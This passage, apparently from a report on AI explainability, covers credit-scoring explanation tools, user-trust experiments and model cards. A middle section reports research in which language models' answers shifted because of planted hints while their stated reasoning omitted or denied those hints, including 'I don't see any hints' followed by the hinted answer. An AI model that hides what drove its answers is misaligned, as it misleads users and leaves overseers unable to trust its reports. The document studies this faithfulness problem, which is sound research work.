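Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. The gradient methods fell into two pairs, and methods agreed within a pair but disagreed across pairs. One pair measures how much a small change in an input would affect the model's output, and the other measures how much the input's actual value has contributed to that output. For a borrower with no debt, the first dollar of debt might matter a good deal even though her current debt has contributed nothing, so the two pairs can disagree and both be faithful to the model.

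When explanation methods disagree, practitioners mostly don't work out which question each method answers. Krishna and colleagues asked 14 people who had encountered such disagreements at work how they dealt with them. Seven had a personal rule of thumb, such as using a favourite method, five had no clear approach, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness. When participants compared pairs of conflicting explanations, about a third of the reasons they gave for preferring one were that it better matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is a bad habit when looking for faults, because the true reasons behind a faulty model's output ought to look strange.

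*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods can give the same wrong explanation.

### FinRegLab's tests of credit tools

The FinRegLab study provides the most useful evidence for lenders because it tested commercial tools on the task lenders need them for. JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth were among its funders. Blattner and colleagues trained four models on real US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. Two were fairly simple, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The other two, a set of boosted decision trees and a larger neural network, used hundreds of inputs. The researchers then selected 3,000 credit card applicants whom the boosted trees would have refused. Five companies supplied the four inputs that,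 according to their tools, had contributed most to each refusal. The researchers also tested four versions of open-source tools.

Nobody knew the true reasons, so the benchmark was four inputs picked at random. In one test, the researchers looked for another applicant who closely resembled the refused one on the four listed inputs, and checked whether the model would refuse that person as well. If it would not, something outside the list must have mattered. In another, they changed the four inputs, mostly for the better, and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. The averages for the complex models were:

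| How the four inputs were chosen | Similar applicants approved | Change in predicted default risk | Refused applicants approved after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, most harmful inputs first | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 | 2% |

LIME did barely better than chance here, but the comparison is a little unfair because two of the three LIME tools ranked inputs by the size of their effect in either direction. Their lists can therefore include inputs that helped the applicant. Two SHAP tools ranked inputs the same way and also did worse than the SHAP tools in the table. On the logistic regression, LIME's four inputs lowered the predicted risk by 12 points on average, compared with 7 for the better SHAP tools, though LIME still did worse on the similar-applicant test. LIME fits a simple weighted sum, so it unsurprisingly does well on a model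 that is nearly one already.

The last column shows that, even with the best tool, changing the four inputs it identified got only 15% of refused applicants approved. In a model with hundreds of inputs, no four have much effect on their own. They appeared to matter far more in the similar-applicant test, probably because applicants who match on four inputs tend to match on correlated ones too. A short list of reasons from a complex model is therefore better read as an indication of which part of the file counted against the applicant than as a full explanation.

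The tools often gave the same applicant different reasons. On the complex models, pairs of the better SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 inputs out of 4, and pairs of LIME tools shared 0.3. When the researchers grouped inputs with similar descriptions, the SHAP figure rose to 2.25. Grouping inputs by type of loan gave 3.1, but there were only four categories, so agreement was easy. Blattner and colleagues describe the better tools as having "a high degree of consistency", which seems to overstate the agreement. Two lenders using the same model and equally good tools could easily send the same applicant letters that differ on two reasons out of four.

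The choice of model mattered even more. With the better SHAP tools, the reasons given for the same applicant overlapped by 30% between the boosted trees and the larger neural network, and by 7% between the logistic regression and the small neural network. The reasons an applicant receives therefore depend heavily on which model the lender uses. This is not necessarily a fault in the tools, since models can learn different patterns from the same data.

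The companies also tried to find each applicant a realistic path to approval within a year, ideally with no more than four changes. For the logistic regression, they suggested an average of eight changes, which would have got 80% of applicants approved. For the larger neural network, they suggested an average of 137 changes, which would have got only 27% approved. The most successful tool on that model reached 73%, but with an average of 538 changes per person, too many to list in a letter.

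FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) concludes that some explanation tools are reliable even for complex models, that no single tool is best at every regulatory task, and that lenders can test tools without knowing the true explanation. The figures support these conclusions, but "reliable" here means that the inputs a tool identified performed better than random or closely related inputs. The study did not evaluate the letters sent to applicants, because the credit bureau required the researchers to mask the names of some inputs.

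### Explanations between opponents

Bordt and colleagues draw a much harsher conclusion from the same kind of disagreement. They accept that post hoc explanations are useful when everyone wants the same thing, as engineers do when they look for a fault in their own model. But a bank that refuses an applicant knows the applicant may want to challenge the decision, so it has an incentive to give reasons that nobody can contest. It also controls the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model.

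In their experiments on a standard set of German loan applications, each applicant had more than 100 different counterfactuals. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked on a boosted-tree model also worked on a logistic regression that had reached the same decision. On diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, but their explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. A bank could defend any of these choices of model and explanation in good faith, but a dishonest bank can also make a discriminatory model's explanations look benign.

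Bordt and colleagues think explanations would be useless to an outside examiner trying to keep a bank honest. To check them at all, she has to be able to run the model on her own cases, and then she would do better to test its decisions directly, for example by comparing the results for men and women. If she also has the source code and the training data, she can catch deliberate manipulation. She still can't prove that a plausible explanation is wrong, because in their view a complex model has no single true reason for a decision.

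The argument is strong for examiners but weaker for applicants, who can't run the model. If a woman who has never missed a payment gets a letter that lists missed payments, she learns that her file probably contains an error, and she can act on that whether or not the decision had one true reason. The claim that no true reason exists also needs care, because once a lender has fixed the reference and the rule for sharing out the gap, each input has an exact Shapley value, which the lender can report correctly or incorrectly.

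A lender could therefore write down its method, reference and groups of inputs before it sees any applicant, which would stop it from choosing the most convenient reasons case by case. Bordt and colleagues object that the explanations would still depend on which of several equally accurate models the lender trained. They are right, but replacing the model changes everyone's letters at once, so it is a clumsy way to disguise the reasons for a particular refusal. Tests with planted causes would also help by excluding tools that miss those causes. Bordt and colleagues accept that such checks can exclude unreasonable methods, but not that they can choose between two reasonable ones.

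In a widely cited 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should stop explaining unreadable models for high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the person affected cannot tell whether it is wrong in her case. This argument applies most directly to methods like LIME, which approximate the model with a simpler one. A Shapley value is an exact answer to a narrower question, but it also leaves out information, such as how debt and missed payments worsen each other's effect.

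Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) take up Rudin's distinction in *Explainable AI Policy* and argue that rules for high-risk systems should specify which kind of explainability they require. They have a commercial interest in this, since their company develops explainable models.

A common objection to readable models is that they predict less well. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators may have to accept some loss of explainability in return for better performance, provided banks have adequate safeguards. Rudin argues that readable models generally lose little accuracy when the data is a table of meaningful facts. The results from the models that Krishna and colleagues trained support her view. On the defendants, logistic regression was 84% accurate, the same as the neural network and slightly better than the tree-based models. On the loan applicants, it was 74% accurate, compared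 with 75% for the best model and 70% for the neural network. These datasets are small, however, and the loan test covered only 200 people. FinRegLab expects machine learning to help most with large and unusual data, where it could help lenders extend credit to millions of people who are hard to assess with traditional models. A lender that wants to use an unreadable model could reasonably be asked to show how much more accurate it is than a readable one on the lender's own applicants.

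Explanation tools also disagree about readable models. On FinRegLab's logistic regression, any two of the better SHAP tools shared, on average, only 2.4 reasons out of 4. With a readable model, however, an outsider can trace the difference to a choice that somebody made.

### Stated reasoning in language models

Language models can write out reasons for their answers, and researchers test whether those reasons are accurate mainly by giving the model a known reason to change its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to A, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

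Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023 and found that such hints systematically shifted models' answers, while the models' reasoning never mentioned them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls this the foundational demonstration for modern language models, but the models tested predate those trained to reason at length, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, mentioned hints that had changed their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity did not explain the omissions. In a further experiment, training rewarded the models for using hints, and they used them more often but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

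Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, and the hints changed 10,276 answers. The share of changed answers in which the reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did. When hints exploited a model's tendency to agree with people, the share was only 53.9%, which is worrying because chatbot users often reveal their opinions.

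So the low figures of 2025 are not inevitable, but comparisons between studies are unreliable. When Young classified the same 10,276 answers in three ways, the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points. The kind of hint can also matter more than the model. According to Young, another team found that, in a set of logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

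More important for users, a keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also describes a divergence between reasoning and answers in open-weight models. Young suspects that the models suppress the acknowledgement when they write the answer. Part of the gap could also be because answers are much shorter than reasoning. A keyword can also appear without any admission that the hint mattered. Users of most commercial chatbots see the answer and perhaps a summary, so they are likely to miss the part that mentions what changed the answer. Outside researchers can't get the raw reasoning from Anthropic's latest models to test it either.

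Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test is too strict. A model's computation involves far more than a paragraph can hold, so reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They took cases in which three small models had failed the hint test and replaced the reasoning with three dots. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one, so the reasoning had affected the answer in some cases. When the models answered repeatedly, one had close to a 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts, though the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance of mentioning hints in metadata or visual marks.

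Their distinction is fair, but it does little to help someone who asks once and gets one explanation. An explanation that omits what changed the answer has failed at its main purpose, much as a refusal letter fails if it omits a principal reason. Some cases go beyond omission. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and then gave the hinted answer.

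For some tasks, a language model can provide an equivalent of the readable model by translating the question into a short program. A computer runs the program to get the answer, so anyone can check how the answer follows from it. As Young notes, this does not work for open-ended questions, and the program does not explain why the model wrote it instead of another.

Developers can also examine the model with probes, which are small classifiers that make predictions from a model's internal numbers. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), by Mirtaheri and Belkin, reports an experiment with them. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probes predicted whether it would use a hint, and they were as accurate as a second language model that had read all of the reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning were more accurate still. A developer may therefore be able to learn more about what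 drives an answer than a customer who reads all of the text, although a probe of this kind detects only the influence it was trained to detect.

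## What explanations do to users' trust

A user who can't tell whether an explanation is faithful still has to decide whether to act on the output. Researchers study this decision by having people do a task with advice from an AI system, some with an explanation and some without. They often find that explanations make people more willing to follow the advice but hardly any better at telling good advice from bad.

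### Trust as a feeling and as behaviour

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people to rate a statement such as "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" from 1 to 5. Another is to watch what they do, for example by counting how often they change their own prediction to match the model's. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) used both measures, which is sensible because they can give different results. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, similarly distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (whether people find it coherent and understandable) from its utility (whether it helps them achieve their goals).

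Appropriate reliance is a matter of behaviour, measured by how often people follow the system when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong. Suppose a loan officer predicts whether the borrower repaid each of 100 old loans, with advice from a system that is correct on 70 of them. She first gets the advice without explanations, and then gets advice with explanations on a similar set of loans.

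| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the system when it is right (70 loans) | 56 | 63 |
| Follows the system when it is wrong (30 loans) | 12 | 24 |
| Total agreement with the system | 68 | 87 |
| Correct predictions | 74 | 69 |

There are only two possible answers, so the user is correct whenever she follows good advice or rejects bad advice. Without explanations, she makes 56 + 18 = 74 correct predictions, more than the system's own 70. With explanations, she agrees with the system far more often and would probably report more trust in it, but she makes only 63 + 6 = 69 correct predictions.

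If the system is right in a share p of cases, and she follows it in a share a of those cases and a share b of the others, her accuracy is

p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

The explanations raise a from 0.8 to 0.9 and b from 0.4 to 0.8, so she gains 0.1p and loses 0.4(1 − p). The gain and loss are equal when the system is 80% accurate. With a system that is 90% accurate, the same explanations would raise her score from 78 to 83, even though she would catch far fewer of its mistakes. An experiment that reports only final accuracy can therefore make an explanation look good just because the system was accurate.

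Some tasks ask for a number, such as a price, and there researchers often use the "weight of advice":

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the person's final estimate. Someone who first guesses $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of 0.5. The weight measures how far the prediction moved her estimate, but not whether she was right to change it.

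### Experiments with earlier systems

The best-known experiments date from 2018 to 2023, and most used simple prediction models or simulated AI. They are out of date as tests of AI, but the way people respond to explanations probably hasn't changed much.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some people could see its formula. People who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. In the first experiment, they also reported more confidence in the model than people with the hidden eight-fact model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.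 However, their own price estimates were no closer to the model's predictions.

In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, a pricing model added $350,000 for every bathroom, which gave a far too high price for a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the model's formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't, even though the formula should have exposed the error. The explanation was perfectly faithful, since the formula was the model, so faithfulness alone does not help people catch errors. The researchers suspected that the figures distracted people from the odd layout. When they added a note in the last experiment pointing out that the apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared.

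Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations used an AI that was much better at the task than the people. In one study, people working alone detected fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy, the AI with 87%, and the two together with 75%. Anything that makes people defer to such an AI will raise their accuracy, but it would be simpler to let the AI do the task alone.

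Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review. On beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the most common type of explanation reached 88%. In none of the tasks did any explanation, even one written by a human expert, make people significantly more accurate than the answer and confidence alone.

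Yet people liked the expert explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw them rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A company relying on a satisfaction survey would have concluded that the explanations worked.

People may even like explanations that contain no information. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues borrowed this idea from a psychology experiment in which a stranger asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the stranger had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed to a bare request and 93% agreed when the stranger added "because I have to make copies". Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a mock diet app and asked them to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad, which the app recommended for lunch. One group got no explanations, another got real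 ones, and the third got empty ones, such as a request for personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four of the ten people in each of the other groups did. Nine of the ten people with empty explanations said they trusted the algorithm, compared with two of the ten without any. Eight of those with empty explanations also felt they understood how the app had processed the data, compared with six of those with real ones. With ten people per group, all from IT backgrounds, these numbers are only suggestive. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues got a different result in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, where they asked people to pick winning and losing Eurovision songs. People with bogus explanations followed the AI less often than people with none, and participants tended to rely on their own intuition. The results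 may differ partly because most people have opinions about songs but few know how to calculate a diet plan.

Explanations can also lower trust too far. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had people use an image classifier whose explanations either made sense to humans or did not. When the explanations did not make sense, people underestimated the classifier's accuracy, however accurate it actually was. If a model works well for reasons that look strange to people, a faithful explanation may lead them to reject good advice.

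### Clinicians and a biased model

Regulators have hoped that professionals would use explanations to catch a faulty model. A 2023 study in *JAMA*, led by Sarah Jabbour, tested this on 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They used patient descriptions and chest X-rays to judge whether acute respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI advice they received came from a reasonably accurate model and some from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps that coloured the parts of the X-ray the model had used most.

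| Advice | Change from 73% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps for the biased model highlighted bones, where low density is a sign of age, rather than the lungs. That should have been a strong hint, but the heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11.3 points lost to the biased advice, and the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped, but even the largest gain in that range would leave much of the loss in place.

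Image explanations seem to add little for specialists, even when the AI is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. It rose to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but this further gain was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, under a sixth of the total, as having a low risk of bias.

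### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to change how people used explanations, not the explanations themselves. For each photograph of a meal, their 199 participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute for it. A simulated AI gave advice and was right about the main ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw the advice and its explanation straight away. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for the advice. The researchers call these three designs "cognitive forcing".

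When the AI was wrong, people without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for people using one of the forcing designs and 8% for people who saw the advice immediately. Forcing reduced the share who copied the AI's mistake from 64% to 48%. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no difference to accuracy, and both groups with AI did better than people without it.

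Participants who gave higher trust ratings tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, and participants least liked the designs that best protected them from its mistakes. A company that chooses its interface by user ratings is therefore likely to choose one that leaves users more prone to accepting the AI's mistakes. Designs that forced people to think also helped those who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't, at least on the full task of identifying the ingredient to replace and choosing the best substitute.

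Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a hint of the same benefit. In their third experiment, people wrote down their own price estimates before they saw any model. Those who could see the model's formula corrected its mistakes better than people shown the formula in the first two experiments.

### Chatbot answers, sources and contradictions

A chatbot's explanation is usually part of its answer. It gives reasons to believe the answer, which may differ from the reasons the model produced it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such explanations on 308 people. Participants answered difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta gave each person four right and four wrong answers. Each answer came with a paragraph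 of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The researchers had prepared the text in mid-2024 with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine.

The first two columns of figures below show the participants' accuracy. The last two show what their average accuracy would be if the chatbot were right half the time, as Theta was, or nine times out of ten, assuming people reacted the same way.

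| Theta's answer came with | Theta right | Theta wrong | Average at 50% right | Average at 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources were better, because they increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. As in the loan example, the best design depends on how accurate the chatbot is. Sources alone work slightly better for a chatbot that is right half the time, but on these figures, giving both sources and an explanation works better for any chatbot that is right more than about 57% of the time. Current chatbots are generally well above that on factual questions. Even so, someone who copied every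 answer from a chatbot that was 90% accurate would score 90%, well above anything in the last column. With an accurate chatbot, people lose more by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong, which probably made their participants unusually likely to reject right answers.

Without sources, people rated the justifications for wrong answers about as highly as those for right answers (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7). *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues similarly found that people who saw one explanation at a time rated unfaithful explanations as highly as genuine ones.

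Sources work best if people read them, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but ignored them. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and they spent about twice as long on each question. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which is not true of every chatbot's citations.

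Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered "yes" but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at just under half. People agreed with these wrong answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions occurred by chance in three particular questions, so the questions themselves may explain part of the gap. Still, most people accepted an answer that simple arithmetic could have refuted. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that people notice whether a chatbot is consistent more than whether it is correct. If so, a consistently wrong chatbot would be harder to catch than an erratic one.

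The length of an explanation may also affect trust. Kim and colleagues cite psychology research in which people prefer longer, more detailed explanations. Developers train chatbots partly on human preferences, which would encourage long answers. But Kim and colleagues' own explanations were all single paragraphs of at most 180 words, so their experiment does not show whether longer ones would have persuaded more people. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* also cites work by Steyvers and colleagues, who found that people overestimate a language model's accuracy when they see the explanations it gives by default.

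### Stated uncertainty

A chatbot can also warn users that it may be wrong. *PaperTrail* (2026) reviews several experiments on such warnings. In one, expressions of uncertainty reduced reliance on wrong answers, and in another, highlighting the parts of an answer in which the model had low confidence helped people find errors. Bo and colleagues tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words and a version that withheld the direct answer. These measures could reduce overreliance, though they often slowed users down. They did not reliably improve appropriate reliance, apparently because people became more sceptical of right answers as well as wrong ones.

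A warning lowers people's trust in every answer, while an explanation tends to raise it. To help people rely on the model appropriately, a warning has to appear mostly on wrong answers, and that depends on how well the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. Bansal and colleagues had to recalibrate their model's confidence scores before showing them to anyone, because the raw scores were poor.

### What the combined evidence shows

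Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. Performance depended more on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both. In one experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the AI was better, adding a person usually reduced performance.

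The same researchers have since built a version that updates itself, using AI agents to find studies and extract the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. As before, people with AI did better overall than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35, although only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone.

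This time, explanations were associated with a larger gain over people working alone, but this is only weak evidence against the earlier finding. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. They report the association only for the comparison with people working alone. That gain was also largest where the AI was better than the people, and in those cases anything that makes people defer to the AI will raise their scores.

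### Why the effects are weak

Researchers disagree about what goes wrong. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely make the effort to study each explanation and instead treat its presence as a sign that the AI is competent. In their experiment, the explanation appeared next to the photograph and listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Anyone who compared the two could have seen that the main ingredient was missing from the list, but hardly anyone did. The unread sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment also support this view.

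Effort can't be the full explanation, though, because thinking harder only partly undoes the influence of a wrong answer once people have seen it. When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing designs found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had never seen its advice.

Jabbour emphasises understanding instead, since a clinician has to grasp both what the heatmap shows and what it implies about the model. A patch of colour over the collarbones is a warning only to someone who realises that the model may be inferring the patient's age from the bones. Many users are less able to judge an explanation than these clinicians, because they ask an AI when they can't work out the answer themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* studies people in that position. They have little to judge an explanation by except how convincing it sounds,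 whereas they could compare a source with the claim it supports.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that an explanation may add nothing if the AI is far more accurate than the user, because there are few mistakes the user could correct. It may also add nothing if the screen already shows a good confidence score, because the user then knows which answers to doubt. They also tried showing arguments for both possible answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve, perhaps because they didn't know the right answer either.

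Each of these accounts can be true of different tasks, and each calls for a different remedy. If users aren't reading the explanation, the interface can slow them down. If they can't check it, they need sources or training. If it adds nothing, the company could leave it out, unless the law requires it or someone other than the user needs it.

### Where explanations have helped

Explanations most clearly improved decisions when the advice was right. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, they raised clinicians' accuracy, but all the advice in the study was correct, so clinicians could have scored perfectly by always following it. The study is useful evidence that explanations can help clinicians overcome unwarranted doubt, but it could not test whether they help clinicians catch errors.

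Explanations helped people catch errors mainly when the error was easy to see. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer improved accuracy by 5% on Bansal and colleagues' book reviews but lowered it on beer reviews and logic questions. The AI's mistakes on books were mostly on reviews that people found easy, and participants said they ignored its help more often. Contradictions in a chatbot's answer seem to help people catch errors in a similar way. *PaperTrail* cites earlier research in which explanations improved people's judgement of when to trust a system mainly when accompanied by suitable confidence information.

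In the apartment experiments, explanations of simple models also taught people how the model behaved. This could be useful to someone who works with the same model every day and needs to predict what it will do, even if it doesn't help her with a particular case.

A company that wants to know whether its explanations help should test them on cases that include known errors, count how often users follow right and wrong advice, and compare the explanations with a plain confidence score. Eiband and colleagues would add a group that gets an explanation with no information, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of being given any reason.

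### Contesting a decision

In all of these experiments, people received advice and made the final choice themselves. A refused loan applicant instead has to judge whether the lender's decision is worth challenging. None of the experiments tested whether explanations lead people in that position to challenge the right decisions, so this benefit remains largely an assumption.

The closest evidence suggests that explanations can make people less likely to question wrong answers. Kim and colleagues let participants write a follow-up question to Theta or say that they were satisfied. When Theta gave a wrong answer, 65% wrote a question if it came without an explanation or sources, compared with 28% if it came with an explanation. Eiband and colleagues quote a related worry that companies might use an empty explanation "as a psychological tool to soothe users". An explanation in a refusal letter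 could similarly soothe an applicant who has good grounds to complain.

But unlike Kim and colleagues' participants, an applicant can check a specific reason against her own history and notice, for example, that a letter wrongly lists missed payments. A refusal also gives her a strong motive to check. She is much less able to judge whether the model gave a true fact too much weight.

A proper test would count challenges to wrong decisions separately from challenges to right ones, as measures of appropriate reliance do for agreement. If letters with reasons led more people to challenge every refusal, lenders would have more work, but the challenges would be no better a guide to which refusals were mistaken. Researchers could give volunteers invented credit files and refusal letters, base some of the refusals on errors, and test whether specific reasons help people find the errors more often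 than stock phrases do.

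## What model cards and system cards contain

A refused applicant can check the facts in her letter, but she can't see how often the model is wrong about people like her. Developers can put that kind of information in a model card. Mitchell and colleagues proposed nine sections for these cards and left developers free to adapt them. This is a short card for the lender in the loan example, with invented entries:

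| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model details | Credit score, version 3.2, March 2026. Built by the lender's analytics team. Boosted decision trees that use debt, missed payments and length of credit history. |
| Intended use | Deciding applications for personal loans of up to $25,000. Not for mortgages, business loans or setting interest rates. |
| Factors | Likely to matter: age, sex, race, source of the credit file. Tested: age only. |
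| Metrics | Share of borrowers the model gets wrong at the pass mark of 620, with both kinds of error counted separately. |
| Evaluation data | 10,000 loans made in 2023 and followed for two years. |
| Training data | 80,000 loans made from 2019 to 2022. Borrowers under 25 took out 8% of them. |
| Quantitative analyses | Errors: 4% overall, 3% for borrowers aged 25 and over, 13% for those under 25. |
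| Ethical considerations | A wrong refusal may push someone towards more expensive credit. |
| Caveats and recommendations | Every borrower in the test had already passed an earlier model, so the error rate for other applicants is unknown. Nobody has yet explained the gap between age groups. |

Some sections cover more than their names suggest. Mitchell and colleagues want the intended use section to also include uses the developer has ruled out, an idea they took from warning labels on food and toys. They want the factors section to list separately what probably affects accuracy and what the developer actually tested, and to explain any difference. This lender would have to explain that US lenders generally can't ask applicants about race or sex, except for mortgages. Factors can also include equipment and surroundings, such as the camera and lighting for a face detector.

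Mitchell and colleagues made their biggest concession on training data. They wanted cards to describe it as fully as the test data, but accepted that companies may want to keep it private and asked for at least a breakdown of the training data by group. One of their two sample cards, for a program that scores how toxic an online comment is, describes the training data as proprietary and names only a few sources, including comments on Wikipedia and the *New York Times* site.

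That sample card also shows why each release needs its own card. The program's first version performed badly on comments with words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The fifth treated such comments much more evenly, so a customer who read the card for one version would be badly misinformed about the other.

### Why results need splitting by group

The lender's overall error rate comes from a weighted average:

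(9,000 × 3% + 1,000 × 13%) / 10,000 = (270 + 130) / 10,000 = 4%

Nine in ten borrowers in the test were 25 or over, so the average error rate is close to theirs. A card with only the 4% average would not show that the model is wrong more than four times as often about younger borrowers as about older ones. A bank thinking of licensing the model also needs the separate rates for planning. If half its applicants were under 25 and each group's error rate stayed the same, the bank should expect errors in 8% of cases.

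The type of error matters as well. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting several error rates, because the people who run a system and the people it judges may worry about different mistakes. Suppose the lender's 400 errors break down like this:

| | 25 and over | Under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repaid | 8,550 | 920 |
| Of these, the model would refuse | 135 (1.6%) | 110 (12%) |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 450 | 80 |
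| Of these, the model would approve | 135 (30%) | 20 (25%) |

If the lender cares mainly about bad loans, the model looks slightly better on younger borrowers, because it misses a smaller share of their defaults. But it would refuse 12% of the younger borrowers who repaid. Of the 170 younger borrowers it would refuse, 110 repaid, so nearly two thirds of those refusals would be mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues also want results for combinations of traits, and they cite a court case as an example. In 1976, a court rejected a claim that General Motors discriminated against Black women, because the company had hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in the factories, so Black women got neither kind of job. The other sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, shows a milder version of the problem. The program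 missed many real smiles on men as a whole, but on older men it was especially likely to detect smiles that weren't there.

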